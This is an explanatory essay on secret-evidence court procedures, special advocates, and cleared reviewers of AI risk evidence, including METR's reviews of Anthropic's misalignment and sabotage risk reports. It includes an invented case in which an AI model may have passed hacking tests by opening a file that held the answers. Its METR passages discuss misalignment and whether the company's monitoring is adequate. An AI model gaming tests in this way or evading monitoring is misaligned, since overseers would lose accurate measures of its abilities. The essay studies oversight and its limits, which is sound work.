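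For this reason, Ouseley wanted courts in Northern Ireland to require closed witness statements well before the hearing. Delay also occurs much earlier in a case. In a claim by two men who say British intelligence contributed to their detention and torture, the government applied for a CMP in April 2022, and the judge made the declaration in June 2025. Solicitors Journal's *Elbuzidi and Alharati v FCDO* reports that the High Court has since ordered the government to disclose its documents in phases.

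The advocates have little support. They depend on the Special Advocates' Support Office, whose staff carry papers to and from their safes and pass on their messages. The advocates have praised these staff and told Ouseley that changes in 2018 had markedly improved the service. But McCullough wrote in 2023 that the advocates' pay rates had not changed since 2001, and conditions were worst in Northern Ireland, where advocates lacked suitable facilities.

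Advocates also struggle to find earlier closed judgments. A lawyer in an open case can search thousands of rulings for one that helps, but a special advocate may not know that a closed judgment exists, even if it settled an important point of law. The government promised a database while the 2013 bill was before Parliament. It later set up a library of paper copies at the Royal Courts of Justice in London, but has admitted that the library did not help advocates as intended. Both sides still rely on colleagues' memories, and the government's lawyers have more colleagues who attended the earlier hearings.

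The advocates said in 2011 that they also could not in practice call evidence, although the rules allow it. They would have to find an expert with the right clearance who is free to work against the government, and many cleared specialists work for the government or its contractors. They cannot describe the secret problem to anyone else to find out who might help. Without a client to pay for the search or suggest a name, an advocate can usually only cross-examine witnesses.

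Cross-examination may be enough when the dispute concerns ordinary events. A good barrister can notice that two reports of a meeting give different dates, or that an informer had a reason to lie. In a technical dispute, the barrister may not recognise a mistake. The government's scientist will usually know more than anyone else in the room, and the judge is no better able than the barrister to tell whether an answer is evasive or correct. The lack of an expert therefore matters most for chemical tests, reactor models and AI evaluations, where the danger depends on a measurement.

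### The review and the response to it

Parliament required a review of the Act after its first five years, which ended in June 2018, but ministers did not appoint Ouseley to conduct it until February 2021. He asked for evidence from lawyers, officials and outside groups, and compiled a list of cases. In *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021), McCullough introduced a submission from 33 special advocates who together had experience of every case under the Act. They said the government had broken promises it made to get the bill through Parliament, making closed hearings more unfair than necessary.

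Ouseley counted 54 applications for declarations in the five years, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. Judges granted most of them. The English cases were mainly claims about British actions abroad, such as alleged complicity in torture, and challenges to decisions on passports and travel documents. He concluded that the Act was achieving its aims and that most of the fears raised in Parliament had not come true. But his terms of reference covered how the procedure worked, not whether Parliament should have created it, so the fairness of deciding cases on secret evidence was outside his review.

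He made 20 recommendations and called some of them urgent. The UK government replied in *Closed material procedure* (2024), eighteen months after publishing his report. It agreed to pursue seven changes to court rules and guidance and rejected four others. The table gives its answers to the proposals that would most affect special advocates.

| Ouseley's proposal | The government's answer in May 2024 |
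|---|---|
| Let advocates file their own closed grounds of challenge | Yes, if the committee that writes court rules agrees |
| Put the confidential channel to clients into the rules | Yes, through guidance for the courts |
| Urgently decide what support advocates need, and pay for it | More training and an office in Northern Ireland, with no date or budget |
| Build a searchable database of summaries of closed judgments | Yes, plus a database of full judgments, but it "will take some time" |
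| Let advocates attend settlement talks | No: they would have little to do there and might let secrets slip |
| Require closed witness statements well before hearings in Northern Ireland | No: it would disrupt ordinary cases too |
| Use taint checks where there is a reason to | The government wants one for every appointment |

None of the 20 recommendations directly addressed advocates' difficulty in finding an independent expert. Better training and a database would help advocates with the law, but would not help them judge whether a laboratory had measured something correctly.

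### The advocates refuse new work

By the time the government replied, most special advocates had lost patience. McCullough stopped accepting new appointments in October 2023. Lord Sandhurst, a Conservative peer whose party was then in power, supported him the next month and argued in *Special Advocates* (2023) that the neglect broke assurances to Parliament and endangered the rule of law. On 15 April 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 senior barristers, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new cases, though they did not abandon existing clients. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), the 25 were most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

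Most special advocates' refusal to accept new work could have halted closed cases. Rozenberg (2024), in *Most special advocates will not accept new work in closed civil proceedings*, warned that a judge's recent order might fail because a former civil servant suspected of leaking secrets could not find an advocate. McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, called the government's reply a profound disappointment and said he would return only when ministers had carried out Ouseley's recommendations.

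Closed cases continued after the refusal began. Al-Libi, for example, still got the two advocates he wanted. UK Human Rights Blog (2024) noted that Richard Hermer, whom the new Labour government chose as Attorney General in July 2024, had acted in many closed cases. New advocates have also joined, including Emilie Pottle (Temple Garden Chambers, *Emilie Pottle appointed as a Special Advocate by the Attorney-General*, 2025). It is unclear how many of the 25 have gone back to taking new cases, so a client may still have fewer experienced lawyers to choose from.

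In the year to June 2025, the government made 13 applications. Judges made 16 declarations, some on earlier applications, and revoked none. Eleven of the 13 applications concerned the relocation of Afghans to Britain, a very different subject from the torture claims that ministers had used to justify the Act. The annual reports now list each case with its dates, as Ouseley recommended, but they still come late. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of closed material procedure report* (2026), for the year to June 2024, appeared in February 2026.

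In January 2026 an incident in al-Libi's case raised doubts about the advocates' independence. MI6 had objected to Toney having the files from Abu Zubaydah's case. She asked to keep them until a hearing in February, because without them she might be at an unfair disadvantage. On 20 January, government legal staff entered her chambers and took papers from her safe, including legally privileged documents. Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office* reports that they also deleted files from her laptop.

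Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* summarises Chamberlain's June ruling. The instruction came from MI6's lawyers, but he did not find that they had acted for an improper purpose. He criticised the conduct of MI6, the Government Legal Department and the support office in five respects, and found no basis for officials' suggestions that Toney had behaved improperly. But he also held that advocates may use closed documents from one case in another only with the government's consent or the court's permission, which will make Toney's way of winning disclosure harder to repeat.

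The incident also weakens an argument the Supreme Court relied on in Tariq. The support office belongs to the Government Legal Department, which also defends ministers in these cases. In 2011 the court accepted that the department kept the two jobs separate internally, and Lord Mance thought any lapse would soon come to light. This lapse did soon come to light, but only after the papers had gone. Chamberlain has put off deciding further steps until the government finishes its own inquiry into what went wrong.

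### The 200-task case in a closed court

Suppose the developer in the invented case asks the High Court to overturn the block on its model. The nearest real cases are company challenges to orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or undo takeovers. In FTDI Holding's challenge, the judge made a declaration four days after the government applied for it. The developer's own lawyers could still argue openly for a milder remedy. Bank Mellat won its case partly with a similar argument.

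The developer should prepare carefully for its meeting with the special advocate, since this may be their last real conversation. Although the developer doesn't know what is in the file, it knows how such tests go wrong. It could ask the advocate to look for near-copies of the same task, a scoring program that counts a crashed computer as a successful attack, and solutions that were already on the internet. Such a list can partly replace instructions, because a lawyer can use it to recognize errors.

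The advocate then reads the file. Counsel's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* reports an immigration case in which judges required officials to give special advocates the material that an assessment's author had used to justify its conclusions. By that standard, the advocate should receive the tasks, the model's attempts and the scoring records, as well as the regulator's summary. She could probably spot obvious near-copies. She could also press for the developer to see the scores by category, though the judge would have to refuse if publishing them would damage national security.

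The advocate would need an expert to check the scoring, because a lawyer alone can't tell a working attack from one that only looks as if it works. The check could be short. If 24 of the model's 124 recorded successes were false, just enough to bring the score down to the limit, an expert who checked 20 at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding no errors. If the sample had no errors, the advocate could drop the point, while a few errors would justify checking all 124.

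She may also find something that only the developer can explain. Suppose she sees in the records that in 30 tasks the model opened a file on the test computer shortly before it succeeded. If the file contained the answers, those successes are weak evidence that the model can hack, and without them it solved only 94 of the 200 tasks. The developer may have seen its model do this before. But asking the developer would reveal how the regulator built the test, and the regulator would see the question before the judge decided whether to allow it.

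At the closed hearing, the advocate would cross-examine the scientist who designed the test. If the scientist said the file was harmless, the advocate would have no witness to contradict him. The judge would also be deciding whether the regulator had acted lawfully and reasonably, which is an easier standard to meet than proving that the score was right. If the developer lost, the open judgment might say only that the judge had considered the scoring and found no error that affected the decision, and the developer would not learn that anyone had asked about the file.

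Delay would be a problem even if the advocate won. LetterOne, an investment company, challenged an order, made under the same 2021 Act, to sell a British broadband firm. The government applied for a CMP in April 2023, the judge ruled on disclosure in February 2024, and the final judgments came in November 2024. An AI developer that had to wait nineteen months to learn whether it could sell a model would probably have replaced the model by then.

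## How have errors in secret evidence come to light?

A judge who hears secret evidence from only one side may never learn that it was wrong. In four well-documented episodes, however, an inspector, a journalist, a newly appointed reviewer and a group of physicists exposed weaknesses in what a government had told a court. The judges hearing the cases found none of these weaknesses themselves, though they sometimes took substantial action once someone else had found them.

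### Surveillance applications that nobody opposed

When the FBI asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for a wiretap, the judge hears only from the government, and the target rarely gets a chance to contest the order later. In 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded the next year with the Woods Procedures. Under these, an agent must keep a file of documents supporting every factual claim in an application, and a supervisor must check the file.

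The best-known failure concerned Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI told the court there was probable cause to think he was a Russian agent, and judges approved four applications to monitor him in 2016 and 2017. After the surveillance became a bitter political dispute, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. Its *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) appeared more than three years after the first application. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* reports 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications.

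The FBI's applications to surveil Carter Page misled judges in large part by omitting facts. For example, the FBI did not tell the judges that Page had reported some of his Russian contacts to another American agency. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was not a source for that agency, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Catching the alteration required comparing his version with the original, which no judge had seen. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had not shown probable cause.

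The inspector general then checked whether Page's case was unusual. Inspectors visited eight FBI offices and picked 29 other applications from the previous five years. In March 2020 they reported apparent errors or poorly supported claims in all 25 applications whose Woods files they could read, an average of about 20 per application. The FBI could not find the original files for the other four.

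A later reassessment made these errors look less serious. According to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), FBI lawyers reviewed all 29 applications again, and the Justice Department then told the court of 209 errors in 27 of them. The department considered four of these errors, in three applications, to be material, meaning they could have influenced the judge's finding of probable cause, but concluded that none had undermined that finding. In another 209 instances, the FBI had evidence for a claim but had not put it in the Woods file, so many of the problems that alarmed the inspectors were filing errors.

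However, the department was assessing its own applications, and the inspector general took no position on which errors were material. A defence lawyer might have found some of the errors it considered minor useful. For example, one application stated that the target had returned from the country whose spying worried the FBI, but according to the supporting document, the trip was to a different continent. The department classed this as a non-material deviation from the source.

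The inspectors checked whether documents supported what the FBI had written, but not whether it had left out relevant facts, so their audit could have passed an application with the most serious problem in Page's case. Justice Department lawyers carried out 30 accuracy reviews and found material errors or omissions in two applications, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications*.

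### What MI5 told the judges

In January 2022 the British Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying an agent of MI5, the domestic security service. The BBC journalist Daniel De Simone had evidence that the man, known in court as X, was a violent extremist who had abused two women. To frighten and control one of them, known as Beth, X had told her that he worked for MI5.

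MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone is its agent. Confirming it could get the agent killed. If MI5 issued denials for people who aren't agents, its refusal to comment on someone else would look like a confirmation. A senior officer, Witness A, told the court that MI5 had kept to this policy when it spoke to De Simone about X in June 2020.

That was false. *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) describes how MI5's head of communications told De Simone that X was an agent, to persuade him to leave X out of a story. The two men spoke nine times, once for 45 minutes.

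The false statement helped persuade the judge to allow a closed material procedure, because MI5 would have had less reason to withhold the information from the BBC if the judge had known that MI5 had already shared it with them. The resulting secrecy then protected the statement from scrutiny. The government's lawyers correctly pointed out that the statement had not decided the main issue, and the BBC did not ask the court to lift the ban on identifying X even after the truth came out.

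The BBC's special advocates suspected a problem within weeks. They asked for notes of the calls, and when the government said there were none, they sent eleven more questions. In reply, the government claimed that MI5 had no policy of recording all such calls, although it did have one. The government also argued that the BBC had never said MI5 had confirmed X's role.

The BBC had never said so because it did not know anyone was asking. De Simone had stated openly that Witness A's account did not match his memory, and he had a recording that disproved the claim. The special advocates were trying to test that claim, but they had by then read the closed material, so the rules barred them from freely asking him what he meant. The government's answers arrived five days before the main hearing, which left almost no time to pursue the matter.

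The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects MI5's surveillance work, came closer to the truth. In August 2022 its inspectors found a record authorising the head of communications to tell De Simone about X if necessary. Their draft report in February 2023 concluded that he had done so. MI5 denied it, and IPCO, which had no independent evidence to check the denial against, accepted it in its final report in March 2024.

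De Simone told MI5 in November 2024 that he planned to report the false evidence. Government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by Witness A's entire account. In December, members of MI5's legal team listened to a recording of one of the calls at the BBC's offices, and in January the government conceded that the evidence was false. The false account had gone uncorrected for nearly three years. It had also misled the tribunal hearing Beth's claim against MI5, and the tribunal had praised how far MI5 went to uphold its policy.

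MI5 then investigated internally, and Sir Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's most senior legal official, investigated externally. Both concluded that honest mistakes were to blame. Neither had asked De Simone what else he remembered or had recorded, and Carr and colleagues refused to rely on their conclusions. The judges also found that the open version of Jones's report was not a fair account of the closed one, because it left out IPCO's earlier view that MI5 had broken its policy. MI5 gave the special advocates the closed version only after Chamberlain indicated that he would probably order it to.

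Sir John Goldring, IPCO's deputy commissioner, led the further investigation the court had asked for, and his findings were much harsher. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the head of communications knew throughout what he had told De Simone, as did others in MI5. Goldring also found that nobody had properly authorised the disclosure. It took four inquiries, counting IPCO's original one, to reach this account, even though the recording had existed since 2020.

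ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reported that MI5 had apologised to Beth and paid her compensation, and that the Home Secretary had promised stronger oversight. But on 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest. The police can still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026).

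In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator Green (2026) accepts some of the court's reasons, namely that the people involved dispute the findings against them and that a court can't simply adopt another investigator's conclusions. He is less persuaded by the argument that a fine would take money from fighting terrorism, since courts fine water companies that could otherwise spend the money on reducing pollution. He also doubts that prosecutors will act, because they must apply their own public-interest test. If he is right, an official who is caught misleading a closed court may face little more than a reprimand at work.

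Beth's lawyers report that the tribunal in her case called for unannounced inspections to test whether public bodies are telling the truth (Centre for Women's Justice, *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence*, 2025). Such inspections could catch false statements earlier.

### The leaked list of Afghans

In February 2022 someone working for the British military emailed a spreadsheet to people outside the government, not realising how much it contained. It held details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak in August 2023, when extracts appeared on Facebook. On 1 September a High Court judge banned anyone from reporting the leak or revealing that the ban existed.

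The ministry feared that publicity would alert the Taliban to the list, and that the Taliban would use it to find and kill people. Officials thought up to 100,000 people, including relatives of those listed, might be in danger. The government secretly set up a relocation scheme for those at highest risk, and later estimated its cost at about £850 million. Voters did not know about the spending or the secrecy, so they could not object to either.

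Several news organisations had found out about the leak and could argue against the injunction in private hearings, but they could not see the intelligence used to support the injunction. Their special advocates could look for gaps in the official forecast but had no independent information about the Taliban's intentions. The secrecy also made it hard to consult Afghans on the list or outside specialists who might have had such information.

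Chamberlain, who also handled the MI5 case, extended the injunction twice and then decided in May 2024 that it should end. He thought there was a significant possibility that the Taliban already knew about the list. Most of the people on it were not going to be relocated, and the secrecy kept them from taking precautions. The Court of Appeal disagreed that summer and kept the injunction in force, which was understandable with so many lives apparently at stake.

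In early 2025 the new Defence Secretary, John Healey, asked a new assessor, the retired senior defence intelligence official Paul Rimmer, to review the danger. Rimmer found that the Taliban already held much other information about their former opponents, and that merely appearing on the list was unlikely to make someone a target. He also suggested that the government's response might have increased the list's value. Chamberlain lifted the injunction on 15 July 2025, after more than 22 months, because the review had undermined the evidence on which he and the appeal judges had relied.

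The original assessment may still have been reasonable. In 2023 officials had less evidence of how the Taliban would treat former enemies, and underestimating the danger could have been fatal. But until 2025 the courts had no assessment from someone who could read the intelligence and had no part in the earlier estimates, and they got one then only because a minister chose to ask for it.

The lower estimate may also be wrong. In October 2025 researchers gave a parliamentary inquiry a survey in which dozens of Afghans affected by the leak said that relatives or colleagues had died because of it. A survey can't establish why the Taliban killed someone, but nobody could openly collect even this kind of evidence while the injunction was in force.

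### The hydrogen bomb in the library

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had read published material, toured weapons plants and interviewed people who worked in the field, all without access to secrets. The government argued that the article nevertheless contained secret data under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication.

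Some of the evidence was secret, and the magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read it but could not discuss it with the editors. But unlike the BBC's special advocates, they had scientists on their side. Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory argued that a competent reader could work out the main ideas from public sources, including an encyclopaedia article by Edward Teller, who helped invent the bomb. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, also challenged the government's claims about the danger.

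The government had respected experts too. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on nuclear weapons, supported keeping the information secret. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it brought together important ideas, not all of them public, and might help a country build a bomb sooner. His concern was reasonable, because collecting scattered facts and identifying the right ones can save a weapons designer a lot of work. The lawsuit created a similar hazard, because readers could infer from it that Morland had got something right.

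In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed information about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials said someone had declassified it by mistake, and Judge Warren still refused to lift the injunction. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the bomb's design in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day.

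The experts showed within weeks that much of the supposed secret was public, but they did not persuade the judge. The injunction ended when the publication of Hansen's letter made it pointless. This is an uncomfortable way to correct a mistake about hazard information, because if the government had been right about the danger, the letter would have caused the harm that the injunction was meant to prevent.

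### Finding the fault

| Case | What the government told the court | Who could test it at the time | What exposed the fault | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter Page | Facts suggesting that he was a Russian agent | Officials inside the government | An inspector with access to the files and witnesses | Over three years from the first application |
| MI5 | It had never confirmed that X was an agent | Special advocates and IPCO, both of whom had doubts | A journalist's notes and recordings | Nearly three years |
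| Afghan list | Publicity could put up to 100,000 people in danger | Special advocates and judges, without an independent assessment | A fresh assessor with access to intelligence | Over 22 months |
| *The Progressive* | The article contained dangerous secrets | Cleared lawyers and rival physicists | Experts using public sources, then a published letter | About six months |

The hydrogen-bomb case was the quickest largely because outsiders could test the claim in a library. Page could not have looked up what the FBI had told the court about him, and Afghans could not see the intelligence about the Taliban. De Simone could disprove MI5's statement because he had taken part in the conversation. If he had kept no notes or recordings, the court would have had to choose between his word and a senior officer's.

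Different kinds of error also need different checks. An inspector can find a wrong date or a false quotation by comparing statements with documents. That method would not have revealed that officials had overestimated the danger to the Afghans, because the officials' file might have supported every sentence even though their forecast was wrong. In the invented case of the blocked AI model, an inspector could find scoring errors, but an independent assessor like Rimmer would be needed to judge whether the score predicts real attacks.

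Access to secret evidence did not guarantee that errors were corrected. IPCO's inspectors had the crucial document but still backed down, and the special advocates asked the right questions but could do nothing when the answers were false. Judges were most useful after someone produced contrary evidence. Once that had happened, Chamberlain pressed MI5 to hand over its closed report, and the American surveillance court ordered the Justice Department to account for the errors in the 29 applications.

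These episodes can't show how often secret evidence is wrong. The record leaves out undetected errors, as well as the many cases in which the evidence may have been sound and nobody had reason to write about it. Ten exposed errors could be half of 20 or 1% of 1,000. The known cases also involve unusually well-placed people. Page had worked for a presidential campaign, and news organisations fought two of the other cases. A less prominent person might never have found out that their file was equally bad.

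The audit of the 29 applications comes closest to measuring an error rate, because the inspectors did not select files they already knew were faulty. Three of the 29, or about 10%, contained an error that the Justice Department considered material. But the inspectors chose the sample by judgment, not at random, so that figure can't be applied directly to the FBI's 3,399 applications of the same kind from those five years.

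## Can cleared technical reviewers stand in for open criticism?

Paul Rimmer's review of the danger to Afghans helped end a secret injunction because he could read the intelligence and knew how to interpret it. Like him, a cleared reviewer is an outside expert who sees protected evidence and reports on it under confidentiality rules. Some AI companies now offer such reviews when they won't publish the evidence. The value of a review depends on who appoints the experts, what they see and what they may say afterwards, as well as their skill.

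### What an expert adds

In the invented case of the 200 hacking tasks, a lawyer who suspected that a file had given the model the answers to 30 of them couldn't contradict the regulator's scientist. An expert could delete the file and run those 30 tasks again. The model solved 94 tasks without opening the file, so if it solved at least seven in the rerun, it would exceed the limit of 100 and the lawyer's suspicion would no longer matter. With fewer than seven, the regulator would have no basis for the block.

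Experts can also criticise a study's design, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about how people used its model Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A careful judge might have spotted the miscounted answer, but probably wouldn't have known about the research on calibration.

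Judging whether a test score implies real harm takes a different kind of expertise. An expert might ask the regulator to have 20 amateurs attempt a realistic attack without the model and another 20 with it. If four succeed without the model and five with it, a score of 62% on the secret tasks is weak evidence of added danger. If 16 succeed with it instead of five, the regulator's case is much stronger.

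### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report. One section covered misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The public version of the *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company could probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment, and describes how it monitors its staff's use of its models. Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section using the internal version.

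In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, so the reassurance weakens as the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

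The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a suspicious outside expert with only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic. This is a strong argument for using cleared reviewers. But readers of the review learn only that the examples counted against the monitoring, so they can't judge how serious the examples were or whether METR read too much into them.

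Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic's terms allowed it to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and after its comments the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, though it doesn't show what the company would have done about a more damaging review. METR similarly warned readers not to treat an evaluation it did for OpenAI as robust formal oversight. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on secret information.

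### More access and less to publish

Anthropic changed the terms in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian-language news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

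On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

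METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Wider criticism would be especially useful here because another specialist might see a reason to prefer one interpretation. Readers lose less by not seeing the evidence when a reviewer is checking something definite, such as whether a company counted its survey answers correctly.

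The reviewers used their access to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A reviewer can also say how much the hidden material matters. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for a pilot study in 2025, so the reviewers could compare the public version with the full text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a later study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it says so. Readers can learn from such a statement whether they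 are seeing most of the case or only a fragment, without learning the secrets themselves.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators need to publish much more than verdicts. If they publish only an overall judgment of a company, she says, nobody can easily tell whether they investigated well, and companies could get away with choosing friendly evaluators. She also wants scientists outside the industry to see the evidence, because an AI catastrophe would harm them too but they gain much less than company employees do from rapid progress. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and that her own team did not publish everything about its methods.

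Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants might disqualify many of METR's reviewers. The critical reviews of October and November are evidence that these ties don't prevent disagreement, but they don't answer the complaint about authority, because METR would have no right to continue its reviews if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

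### The bird-flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, had a comparable problem in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made altered forms of the bird flu H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu in much the same way as people, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The US government asked the board whether scientific journals should publish the results.

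In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, when members read revised papers, heard from both scientists and received a classified briefing from intelligence officials. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

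The board gave public reasons for changing its advice. It said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also made it clearer that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, and officials had found no practical way to share the missing details only with scientists who needed them. But people without clearance couldn't tell how much the secret briefing had affected the votes, or whether they would have found it convincing.

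Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, wrote to the National Institutes of Health in April that officials had designed the second meeting's agenda and list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought the board had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits, partly from people with an interest in the research. He also thought officials had been more concerned with escaping a difficult situation than with analysing it thoroughly.

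Osterholm may have been wrong about the officials' motives, since revised papers and new information are good reasons to change one's mind. But his complaint shows that clearance isn't enough to make a review independent. Board members could read the papers and hear the intelligence, but the government still chose much of what they heard. The public could take the complaint seriously partly because it knew that six members had voted no. If the board had announced only that it now supported publication, people might have dismissed him as a lone dissenter.

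### A board that rejected the government's success stories

Cleared outsiders were more effective in 2014, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The board is an independent federal agency with five members, no more than three from the same party, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme, officials defended it with a list of 54 cases in which they said surveillance had helped against terrorism. Only 12 of these involved the telephone records, and the board studied those 12 using classified documents and briefings.

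For each case, the board asked what the records had added to what investigators already knew or could have learned in other ways. It reported that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case, the programme arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Often the records only confirmed what investigators knew, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

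A critic without clearance could have said that the government's examples sounded weak, but couldn't have checked them against the files. All five board members were lawyers, and they didn't need a laboratory because the evidence was mostly investigators' records. A board like this would be much less able to find faults in a test of a virus or an AI model.

Three members also concluded that the programme was illegal. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed and published their own statements. They argued, among other things, that counting thwarted plots was too narrow a measure of the programme's value, because quickly ruling out an American connection can also be useful. Readers could therefore see that the members disagreed mostly about the law and what counts as a benefit.

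The board's later history shows how easily a president can disable this kind of check. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed all three Democratic members, leaving the board with one member, too few to issue official reports. Two of those removed, the lawyer Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued. In May a federal judge ruled their removals unlawful and ordered them reinstated, but in July the D.C. Circuit put the order on hold while the government appealed. The case was difficult because the law that created the board sets six-year terms but doesn't expressly require the president to have a good reason for removing a member. The trial judge had to infer that protection from the board's purpose and design.

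### Nuclear tests whose results stay secret

Tests of whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon are more secret than METR's reviews. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Its experts know what information would help a bomb-maker, which most of Anthropic's staff don't and shouldn't know.

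When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic said that it does not publish the results of these tests and that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, so even the developer can't check the government's reasoning in detail. For example, if the experts concluded that a model was dangerous because it had corrected a mistake in a weapon design, they might be unable to tell Anthropic what the mistake was.

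More is public about a filter that grew out of this work. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and the company built the filter to recognise them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that in a preliminary test on artificial conversations, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. This is some evidence that the filter can apply the NNSA's list, but not that the list is complete, that the filter would catch people who disguise their questions, or that the unfiltered model was dangerous to begin with.

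The NNSA and Anthropic could publish more details without helping anyone build a bomb, including how many experts took part, how long they spent, whether they compared the model with a search engine, and whether any disagreed with the conclusion. A team from another nuclear laboratory could also repeat some of the tests and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion.

### Who should check the NSA's test?

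The classified hacking test that President Trump ordered in June 2026 has no outside check of this kind. Mingyan Liu proposes one in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). As she reads the order, the NSA's director sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. She argues that nobody outside the process can then catch mistakes.

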